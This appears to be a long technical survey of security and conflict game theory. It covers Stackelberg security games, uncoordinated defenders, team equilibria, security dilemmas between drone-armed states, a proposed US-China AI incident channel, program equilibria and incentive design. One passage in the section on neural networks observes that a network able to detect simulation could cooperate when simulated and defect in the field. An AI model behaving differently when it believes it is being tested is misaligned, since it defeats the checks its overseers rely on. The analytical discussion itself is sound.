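The schedule affects the payoffs only through the coverage probabilities, which makes large problems manageable. There are about 17 trillion ways to post ten guards at a hundred targets, but the defender needs only a hundred probabilities, which a lottery over at most 101 postings can produce. The difficulty of finding the best probabilities depends on which targets the guards can cover together. Xu proved that, for a given set of feasible postings, a fast algorithm for choosing the best posting when each target has a known weight can be turned into one for finding the best commitment, and vice versa.

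### What commitment can gain

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the value of commitment with a small game. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader gets 1 more from U than from D in either column, so the leader plays U. The follower's best response is L, and the leader gets 1. (U, L) is the only Nash equilibrium. If the leader instead commits to D, the follower's best response is R, and the leader gets 2.

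The leader does better still by committing to randomise. Suppose it plays U with probability p. The follower earns an average of p from L and 1 − p from R, so it picks R when p is below 1/2. The leader then averages 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. If p is above 1/2, the follower switches to L and the leader's average drops to p.

At exactly 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 if it picks R but only 0.5 if it picks L. The standard solution concept, strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that it picks R. In symbols, the leader's payoff is

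max over x of max over y in BR(x) of u_L(x, y),

where x is the leader's mixed strategy, u_L is the leader's payoff and BR(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to x. The inner maximum is the tie-breaking assumption: when several responses are equally good for the follower, it chooses the one that is best for the leader. Without this assumption the example would have no optimal commitment, since the leader could keep moving p closer to 1/2 and never quite reach 2.5.

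With it, a leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its Nash strategy. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showed that the leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying.

### Pure or unstable

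A follower has no particular reason to break ties in the leader's favour. When p = 1/2, picking each column half the time is also a best response, and a follower will do this if it slightly misjudges the mix, erring equally often in each direction. The leader then averages 1.5, less than the 2 it could get by committing to D.

The usual answer is for the leader to move slightly off the tie. At p = 0.49, the follower gets 0.51 from R and 0.49 from L, so an accurate follower picks R and the leader gets 2.49. But if the follower watches a hundred rounds and picks L when it has seen U more often than D, tossing a coin if the counts are equal, it picks L about 42 per cent of the time. Each such mistake lowers the leader's payoff by 2, bringing its average down to about 1.65. At p = 0.4, the same follower picks L only about 2 per cent of the time, and the leader averages 2.36. The right distance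 from the tie therefore depends on how well the follower can observe. The follower has little incentive to observe better, since a mistake at p = 0.49 lowers its own payoff by only 0.02.

This fragility is typical of mixed commitments. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They show that if the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure, or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are also random, a pure optimal commitment is stable.

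In the proof, the leader's mixes that make a given follower action a best response form a region with flat sides. The leader's payoff is linear within each region, so it is highest at a corner. If that corner mixes more than one of the leader's actions, it lies where two regions meet, so the follower is tied between two actions. The leader's payoffs from those two actions would be equal only by coincidence. In the example, the regions meet at p = 1/2, where the leader gets 0.5 from one of the follower's actions and 2.5 from the other.

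The potential loss is rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly from the range −W to W, the probability that the leader's optimal strategy is mixed and the follower's alternative would reduce the leader's payoff by no more than Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W. Large losses aren't necessarily common, because the optimal strategy may be pure.

The problem does not arise in zero-sum games, since responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. The theorem does not strictly cover general-sum security games, because their payoffs aren't random draws either. Moving a guard between two targets leaves the payoffs from striking a third unchanged, which would almost never happen with random payoffs. But ties arise in these games for a different reason. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge,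 2018) explains that if the attacker strictly preferred one target, the defender could do better by moving coverage there from the others until another target became equally attractive.

In the two-site contest, suppose the attacker still gains 3 from site A and 1 from site B, but site B is a hospital and the defender loses 5 if an attack on it succeeds. The defender's best commitment is still to guard A with probability 3/4, which makes the attacker's average gain 0.75 at either site. The defender then loses 0.75 on average if the attacker chooses A, as strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes, but 3.75 if it chooses B.

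A more cautious leader can assume that the follower might take any action that earns it within some margin δ of its best payoff, and plan for the one that is worst for the leader. In the two-by-two game with δ = 0.2, the leader would keep p just under 0.4 and get almost 2.4. Bulinski and colleagues recommend this kind of caution but warn that the available methods do not scale to large games. Other researchers have directly modelled the mistakes of imperfectly rational attackers.

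### When the attacker may not be watching

Some attackers cannot observe the schedule, for instance because the officers are undercover, and others don't bother. The players then effectively choose at the same time, and the defender should consider Nash equilibrium instead. In the two-by-two game, this changes the leader's strategy from an even mix to always playing U.

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that a defender in a security game often doesn't have to choose between the Stackelberg and Nash models. If the attacker strikes one target, and any patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them, every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender's Nash strategies are also interchangeable, so whichever one it picks forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy the attacker picks.

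This is because the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff, whatever the defender's own losses. In the hospital example, the guard stands at A with probability 3/4 in both models. The defender's losses affect only the attacker's probabilities, which must make the defender indifferent between the sites. An attacker who isn't watching therefore strikes A with probability 5/8, since 3 × 5/8 = 5 × 3/8.

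However, when the defender guards A with probability 3/4, it expects to lose 0.75 if the attacker watches and breaks the tie in the defender's favour, and 1.875 if the attacker doesn't watch and plays its equilibrium strategy. The safest strategy is to guard A with probability 3/8, which limits the average loss to 1.875 against any attacker, whereas guarding it with probability 3/4 risks an average loss of 3.75. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy would also be its safest.

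Airport checkpoints meet the condition on patrols, because each covers a single place. Air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one team can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker has little interest in targets 3 and 4, and the defender would much rather see an attack on target 1 than on target 2. If the attacker isn't watching, the defender covers 1 and 2 all the time, the attacker strikes 2, and the defender's payoff is −2. If the attacker is watching, the defender covers 1 and 2 only half the time and spends the other half guarding 3 and 4, which nobody would attack. This makes target 1 as tempting as target 2, and the defender's payoff is 9.5.

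In randomly generated games with a single attack, such conflicts between the two models were extremely rare. They were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. In the paper's example, one guard faces two simultaneous attacks on three targets. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded. An attack on either of the other targets causes a loss of 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. A watched defender guards target 1 two-thirds of the time, which is just enough to divert both attacks to the other targets, and loses 5 on average. If the attacker isn't watching, guarding target 1 doesn't deter an attack and reduces the loss there by only 1, so the defender leaves it unguarded and loses 12.5 on average.

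In the commitment model, the attacker needs to learn only the probabilities of the defender's actions, though the defender still has to know the attacker's payoffs. An attacker who can't observe those probabilities would have to know the defender's payoffs to work out an equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest that this difference may be why deployed systems such as ARMOR, which schedules checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, use commitment.

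### Defenders who do not coordinate

At some large ports, the coast guard and the police schedule their patrols separately. *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, by Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, studies how much protection is lost this way even when the agencies have the same goal. Its simplest example has three equally valuable targets in a row. One guard can cover the left or middle target, and the other can cover the middle or right one. If the guards coordinate, they can cover each target with probability 2/3. If they randomise separately, they will sometimes both go to the middle. Suppose each guard covers its outer target with probability q. The middle target is then covered with probability 1 − q². Coverage is equal across the three targets when 1 − q² = q, which gives a probability of about 0.618 for each, compared with 2/3 under coordination.

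The loss is small here, and when all targets are alike, coordination can never improve coverage by more than a factor of about 1.58. With unequal targets, the possible improvement has no limit. Suppose an attack on the middle target would be so attractive to the attacker and so bad for the defenders that a guard must always be there. Coordinated guards can take turns in the middle, so that each outer target is covered half the time. Without coordination, one guard must stay in the middle permanently, and one outer target is always open.

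Agencies that plan one after another can do badly even when the targets are identical. Suppose there are 18 targets in two groups of nine, and each agency can cover either all of its own group or any one target in the other. They could cover every target if each agency covered its own group. But if the first agency plans as though it were alone, it randomises so that it covers each target with probability 1/10. If the second does the same, each target is covered with probability no more than 1/5.

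Jiang and colleagues also simulated two patrol boats on a map of Boston's port, with randomly drawn target values. They measured the defenders' payoff relative to the worst possible outcome. With targets of broadly similar value, full coordination was on average at most 1.04 times as good as the best independent randomising, but up to 1.75 times as good as planning in sequence in the worst order. When a few shared targets were much more attractive to the attacker, these ratios reached 1.43 and 3.35, respectively.

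Agencies with different priorities face a further problem, because protecting one target pushes the attacker towards others. Suppose each defender has one target and the attacker strikes the least protected. Each defender then wants slightly more protection than the others. If full protection costs more than a target is worth, the defenders never reach a stable outcome, because each gains by adding a little at any common level below full protection, and none wants to pay for full protection. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) proves that such games may have no equilibrium even if the defenders randomise. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* (Lou and Vorobeychik, 2015) found that independent defenders often overprotect their targets. The resulting inefficiency grew in proportion to the number of defenders in the paper's simpler models, but usually levelled off in a more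 general one.

The tie-breaking assumption also fails here, because an attacker cannot break a tie in favour of two defenders who want different things. Gan and colleagues therefore had each defender expect the attacker to break ties against it. An exact equilibrium may still not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. But if every defender wants every attack to fail, there are always approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing strategy.

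When several defenders patrol along routes, an equilibrium may not exist. Song, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, consider four districts arranged in a square. One defender divides its patrols between the rows and the other between the columns, and each prefers attacks on a different diagonal. Whichever district the attacker chooses, one of the defenders can redirect the attack by shifting its patrols, so no equilibrium exists in a version adjusted to rule out ties. With two defenders, an equilibrium does exist if patrols may leave parts of their routes unguarded. A central planner could in principle settle such conflicts, but Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, found that no coordination scheme can have all the properties they wanted.

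### Two guards and a shared signal

Independent randomising can weaken a defence even more when guards need each other's help. Suppose an attacker strikes one of two sites, A or B, and two guards stop the attack only if both are there. If they independently stand at A with probabilities x and y, they stop a strike on A with probability xy and a strike on B with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The product of these probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. The guards reach 1/4 at both sites if each tosses a fair coin to choose where to stand.

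They can double their success rate, to one half, by using the same coin tosses. Before the mission, they agree on a secret list of random tosses, and each night both go to the site chosen by that night's toss. Jamming cannot disrupt the plan because they don't have to communicate during the mission, but an attacker who captured the list could avoid them every night.

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the solution concept for teams without such a signal. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the members jointly choose the mixed strategies that maximise the payoff the team can guarantee against one adversary, but each member draws its actions independently. In the example, this guarantee is 1/4. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that no Nash equilibrium is better for the team. Some are much worse, however.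 If both guards always stand at A and the attacker always strikes B, the guards never succeed, but this is also an equilibrium because neither guard can improve the result by moving alone.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem does not hold for such a team, as the lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) also show. The guards can guarantee only 1/4, but they can get at least 1/2 if the attacker fixes its odds first, because both guards can then go to the site it is more likely to strike. The order of commitment therefore matters, even though the two sides' interests are directly opposed.

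Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) showed in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that a shared signal can multiply a team's guaranteed payoff by at most m^(t − 1), where the team has t members with m actions each and payoffs are never negative. The two guards reach this limit, which for them is 2. If four guards all had to be at whichever of five sites was attacked, they would succeed one time in 5 with a signal and one time in 625 without one.

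A shared signal also makes the team's best strategy easier to find. The team can then act as a single player, so a linear program finds the strategy, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. In games with several moves, finding the best strategy is intractable in general even with a signal, according to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025). Without a signal, finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is NP-hard even in one-move games. Basilico and colleagues calculated that, for two team members with ten actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, one method that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 would need more than 2^87 steps. A much quicker method starts from the best strategy with a signal. One member keeps its probabilities from that strategy, and each of the others randomises evenly over the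 actions it would have used. With t team members and m actions each, this can reduce the team's payoff by a factor of up to m^(t − 1).

Finding some Nash equilibrium is easier than finding the best one. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) completed the account of how hard it is to find some equilibrium in these games. With one player on each side, linear programming finds an exact equilibrium quickly. With a team against one adversary, fast algorithms find approximate equilibria but apparently cannot reach very high precision. With two or more players on each side, the problem is as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary general-sum game, even at moderate precision. A fast algorithm may also return a poor equilibrium, such as the one in which both guards wait at A while the attacker strikes B.

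## Theory: how rivals can be given reasons to cooperate

Hostile states usually share at least an interest in avoiding a war that neither meant to start. Most military rivalries are therefore general-sum games, in which each side might have a reason to hold back. Suppose two states patrol the same strait with armed drones. Each can keep its drones near its own coast or send them forward, and must choose without knowing the other's choice.

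| First state's payoff, second state's payoff | Second holds back | Second goes forward |
|---|---|---|
| First holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First goes forward | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Going forward gives each side a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both go forward and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call holding back "cooperating" and going forward "defecting". They write T for the temptation to defect (5 here), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

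### Greed and fear

States can also end up facing each other's drones when neither wants to exploit the other. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma. The steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rivals less safe, and they arm in response. A common model is the stag hunt, a game in which mutual restraint is the best outcome for both. In the drone game, suppose mutual restraint is worth 5, going forward alone is worth only 3, and S is −9 because a state caught holding back may lose its fleet.

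Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. A state that believes its rival will hold back with probability q should do the same if

5q − 9(1 − q) ≥ 3q + (1 − q), or q ≥ 5/6.

Suppose each state is peaceful but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other is an aggressor who will go forward regardless. Then q is at most 4/5, so both go forward. Each sees the other's drones coming and takes them as confirmation that the other is an aggressor.

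In the prisoner's dilemma, even perfect trust is not enough, because a state that is certain its rival will cooperate still does best by exploiting it. The state has a reason to cooperate only if the payoffs change or if exploiting its rival now would put future cooperation at risk. In the stag hunt, reliable information that the rival will cooperate can be enough. Robert Jervis used both games in the 1978 article that made the security dilemma central to the study of international politics. He argued that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, or when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet if the same drone can scout or strike depending on its software.

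### Play without a last round

A state that will meet the same rival again has something to lose by defecting. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, and a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. δ combines the players' patience with the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose also that both states follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever.

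Cooperating for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Defecting earns T once and P in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Perfectly patient states can cooperate as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. If a new weapon raised the temptation payoff from 5 to 9, the threshold would rise to 3/4.

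Slow detection also raises the minimum δ. If a state can defect for k rounds before its rival notices, the left side of the condition becomes δ^k, so δ must be at least 0.79 with a delay of three rounds and 0.93 with ten. Such delays matter for agreements about software, because it is harder to check what a program will do than to count missiles. The threat fails completely if the first defection destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, because a defector that can earn 5 in every later round will defect however patient it is.

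A known last round has the same effect. If both states know that the tenth round is the last, nothing they do in it can affect the future, so both defect. Their choices in the ninth round then can't affect the tenth, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires each state to be sure that the other will reason this way. It also requires defection to be the only equilibrium of a single round, so it doesn't apply to the stag hunt, where two states that trust each other can still cooperate in the last round.

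### Accidents and misread moves

Real states misread each other. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), US and Chinese experts warn that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network, or launched a cyber operation, could leave one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

Grim trigger works badly when states make such mistakes. If each state misreads the other's move 1 per cent of the time, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, and cooperation never returns. A milder rule, tit for tat, copies whatever the rival did in the previous round. After one misreading, the two states take turns defecting until another misreading either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. If the contest lasts long enough, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells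 of the table, however rare the mistakes are, so their average payoff falls to (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

If both states ignore one apparent defection in four, chosen at random, they recover most of what they lose to misreadings, and each averages about 2.97 with the same 1 per cent of misreadings. But if a state forgives more than a third of defections, a patient rival will gain by defecting now and then. A rival that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the other state retaliates.

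Even without mistakes, repeated play can have many outcomes. By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player more than it could secure with all the others against it. In the drone game, each state can secure 1. If one state always cooperates and the other defects every second round, they average 1.5 and 4, so this can be an equilibrium, as can mutual defection. The theory therefore shows that rivals could cooperate, but it can't be used to predict whether they will or on whose terms.

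### Promises and signals

Rivals might settle on a better equilibrium by talking. Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and can't be checked. It works when both sides want to be understood. A captain who announces "keeping left" in a narrow channel has no reason to lie, and an oncoming captain who hears it has a reason to keep left too. Cheap talk doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that plans to defect gains by promising to cooperate.

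The effect of promises is harder to judge in the stag hunt. If two states believed each other's promises to hold back, both would keep their word. But as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out, a state that secretly planned to go forward would make the same promise, because it earns 3 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival also goes forward. The rival therefore can't infer the state's plan from its promise.

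A costly signal can be informative if sending it hurts a lying state more than an honest one. Suppose a peaceful state with the stag-hunt payoffs faces a rival that can't tell it from an aggressor with the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. If the rival believes the signal and holds back, either type of state gets 5 instead of 1, the aggressor by exploiting the rival's restraint. Both would give up as much as 4 to be believed, so the rival can't tell them apart by whether they spend money. Scrapping landing craft might lower the peaceful state's payoff by 1 but the aggressor's by 5, because the aggressor meant to use them, so only the peaceful state would do it.

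James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to make a threat costly. A leader can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie hands, for example by making the threat in public so that abandoning it would be humiliating. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this carries a greater risk of war because neither side can easily back down.

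The rival also has to recognise the signal. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis exercises with 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. It told some of them how far their fictional rival had adopted AI and left the others uncertain. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the two groups' choices in the first round did not differ significantly, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Some players worried that the rival's automated warning systems might be unable to distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Players who didn't know the rival's capabilities made diplomatic approaches more often.

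Fearon argued in 1995 that states can fight even with perfect information, because they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose state A would win a war over a territory with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory is better for both than war. But if a new technology will raise A's chance of winning to 0.9 next year, A will then accept no less than 0.8, whatever it promises today. State B can expect at most 0.2 from then on, while a war now is worth 0.3 to it, so B fights now if it cares enough about the distant future.

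### The AI incident channel

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Each government announced the plan (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026; ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

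Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes such arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and non-binding. The plans include no means of enforcement or verification, so they are not arms control. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November no public statement had specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert.

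Such a channel suits the security dilemma better than the prisoner's dilemma, since it can supply information but can't remove the temptation to defect. How much it supplies depends on who uses it honestly. Suppose a state suffers an intrusion that is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If the rival always reports an accident, and falsely reports one after half of its attacks, a notice raises the probability of an accident to two-thirds. If the rival's government instead learns of only half its accidents in time to report them, a notice is just as likely after an attack as after an accident, and the state learns nothing from it.

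Governments may well learn about incidents late. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the plan with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States set up under a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union to exchange notices about arms control. Those governments reported on weapons they controlled themselves, whereas private companies hold the most advanced AI models, and some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them.

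The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even if sincere, such a promise is what game theorists call cheap talk unless each side can check what the other's systems do.

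### Binding commitments

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling showed how a player can gain by giving up some of its options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy who hoped to frighten it away has less reason to attack. This works only if the enemy sees the bridge burn and the army has no way to rebuild it. A state could similarly commit itself to retaliate by handing the decision to a machine and removing the override, but it would then also be committed to retaliating after a false alarm.

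An unconditional commitment doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma. A state bound to cooperate invites exploitation, and one bound to defect gets a payoff of 1. Both states need a conditional commitment to hold back if, and only if, the other does. When they choose at the same time, neither can observe the other's action before acting, but each might be able to inspect the program that will choose the other's action.

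### Programs that read one another

Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this idea in 2004. Each player submits a program that receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma, known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submits different code against CliqueBot faces defection and earns at most 1.

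This equilibrium is brittle because two slightly different versions of CliqueBot defect against each other, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Two hostile militaries are unlikely to write the same program character for character.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sturdier program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Because the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot by defecting while it cooperates.

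Two DupocBots cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. If a short enough proof of X exists, both programs' proof searches succeed and both cooperate, so X is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the source code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove X itself. Andrew Critch and co-workers showed that the argument still works when the length of proofs is limited, provided the limit is high enough.

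A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and each program before it in the chain copies that cooperation. With ε = 0.1, the chain is nine simulations long on average.

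An opponent that always defects gets T with probability ε and P otherwise, so it gains nothing by defecting if

εT + (1 − ε)P ≤ R, or 1 − ε ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the condition for repeated play, with 1 − ε in place of δ. The two are alike because a program can't detect whether it is being simulated, just as a player in an open-ended contest can't tell whether a round is the last. The condition is a little stricter when opponents randomise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ε must then be at most 1/3.

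With three players, this method may never finish running, because each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues fix this by using a random sequence to set the depth of simulation. If all the programs share the sequence, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure alone. Without a shared sequence, simulation can't sustain all the equilibria that Tennenholtz's programs can.

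All of these programs need to read the opponent's code, and a military has good reasons to hide its own. A rival that can read a program to check that it will cooperate can also read it to find its weaknesses. The rival must also be sure that the code it reads is the code running in the weapon, and that nobody will change it later.

Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption and study programs that receive only a belief about their opponent. That belief might come from querying the opponent without seeing its inner workings, or from knowing which company built it. If the belief is the same whichever program the other player submits, the players face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, greater transparency increased the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

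### When the program is a neural network

A learned agent's weights can be as visible as source code, but they can't be read as a decision rule. CliqueBot could still check whether two sets of weights match, but the slightest retraining would make them differ. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Simulation is still possible because it only requires running the network, but the simulator needs the weights and the same inputs that the network will receive in the field. If the network can distinguish a simulation from a real encounter, it can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the field.

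One workaround is for the network to write a short program that acts for it, so that rivals need to read only the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write such programs, and the best model they tested could predict with up to 88 per cent accuracy whether a human-written program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. The commitment lasts as long as the program controls the weapon and the network can't overrule it.

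Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, drop the requirement that anyone read the code. Each player chooses a number θ, and player i cooperates with a probability that rises with θ_i + γθ_j, where θ_j is the opponent's number and γ measures how strongly each responds to the other. Suppose both start out cooperating half the time in the drone game. A small increase in a player's own cooperation costs it 1.5 per unit, and the same increase in its rival's cooperation is worth 3.5. Raising θ by a little therefore pays if 3.5γ > 1.5, or γ > 3/7. In general, the threshold is

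γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

Above this threshold, two selfish players who adjust their numbers in small steps start to move towards cooperation. Todorov and colleagues found the same threshold when a small neural network determined how each player responded to the other's number. When the network had to learn that response from scratch, it did not reliably reach cooperation, but it did if its starting response was already above the threshold. The model assumes that each player has full access to the other's parameters. It also builds in the response to them, so it doesn't explain how one military's network could predict another's behaviour from its weights.

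### Changing the game from outside

If the rivals can't find their own way to cooperation, an outside party might change the payoffs. This is incentive design. Paccagnan and others did it for drones on one team, where the designer owns every player. Here the designer can set some feature θ of the game, such as a fine, and must live with how the players respond:

choose θ to minimise L(θ, σ*), subject to σ* being an equilibrium of the game G(θ).

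L is the designer's loss and σ* is the players' behaviour. The constraint makes the problem hard because a small change in θ can make equilibria appear or vanish. For example, the designer might fine any state that sends its drones forward. If the fine is below 1, both states still go forward. Between 1 and 2, each state prefers to go forward only if the other holds back. The game then has two equilibria in which one state goes forward and the other holds back, and a third in which both randomise. Above 2, each state does better by holding back whatever the other does. A designer who raised the fine gradually would see no change in behaviour until it reached 1, and then couldn't predict which state would back down.

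Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, avoid these jumps by using correlated equilibria, with the designer as the mediator. They let players miss small gains and, among all the equilibria this allows, select the most random one. This choice is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs. One neural network, trained beforehand, predicts this equilibrium for any game up to a certain size. A second network proposes changes to the game and learns by backpropagating the designer's loss through the first. Thoma and colleagues applied the method to paying several agents under a contract, scheduling jobs on machines, and finding payoffs that would make a given behaviour an equilibrium. The games had between two and sixteen actions per player. For rivals in a crisis, the method's weak point is the assumption that they will trust the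 designer as mediator and settle on the most random equilibrium.

Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, change the players' beliefs rather than their payoffs. A coordinator picks a target outcome and gives each player a conjecture, a rule for how the others will react to that player's choice. In one of their examples, a player choosing x wants to minimise −xy, where y is the other player's choice. If told to expect y = −x, the player minimises x² instead and picks 0. Morri and colleagues prove that suitable conjectures exist under fairly mild conditions, and that players who optimise against them reach the target if each player's problem, as that player sees it, has no false optimum. They illustrate the method on two small games that they can solve exactly, a large coordination problem, and a saddle game.

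At the target, the other players do exactly what the conjecture predicts, so a player who stays there sees no sign that the conjecture is wrong. But a player who tried x = 1 would expect the other player to respond with −1, and could find that the other player had stayed at 0. Military rivals probe each other's reactions all the time, so they would probably discover the error.

Both methods also need a designer, and between hostile states there is no obvious candidate. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but it can't fine anyone. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them. A powerful ally may be able to discipline two smaller states that depend on it. Two equal rivals could each leave a deposit with a neutral party and forfeit it if they defect, but they would have to trust that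 party to judge what counts as defection.

Without such a party, the rival's retaliation has to serve as the fine. Under grim trigger, a defector loses R − P = 2 in every later round, a total of 2δ/(1 − δ) in present value. This reaches the required fine of 2 when δ = 1/2, the threshold for repeated play. A government does have an outside designer's powers over companies in its own territory, and Al-Sayed argues that an incident channel is pointless unless states use those powers to regulate AI developers.

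## Theory: what learning agents can and cannot be proved to reach

A designer can calculate an equilibrium and program an agent to play it. An agent that learns has to reach one by adjusting its policy as it plays, and whether it succeeds depends heavily on the kind of game.

### Learning without regret

Theorists usually judge a learning rule by its regret, which is the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single action against the same opposing moves. After T rounds,

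R_T = max over a of Σ_t u(a, b_t) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t),

where a_t and b_t are the player's and the opponent's actions in round t, and u is the player's payoff. Over 100 nights, the coin-tossing guard loses about 150 to an attacker who always strikes the site worth 3. Standing at that site throughout would have cost nothing, so the regret is 150, or 1.5 a night. A rule is "no-regret" if the average, R_T/T, shrinks to zero or below whatever the opponent does.

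Simple rules achieve this. One of them, Hedge, picks each action with probability proportional to

exp(η × the total payoff that action would have earned so far),

where η sets how strongly the player reacts. This is the log-linear formula again, with the whole history in place of the other agents' current choices. If there are n actions, payoffs span a range M and the designer tunes η to the number of rounds, the expected regret is at most M√(T ln n / 2). In the contest over sites worth 3 and 1, that comes to 0.018 a night over 10,000 nights, even if the attacker knows the rule.

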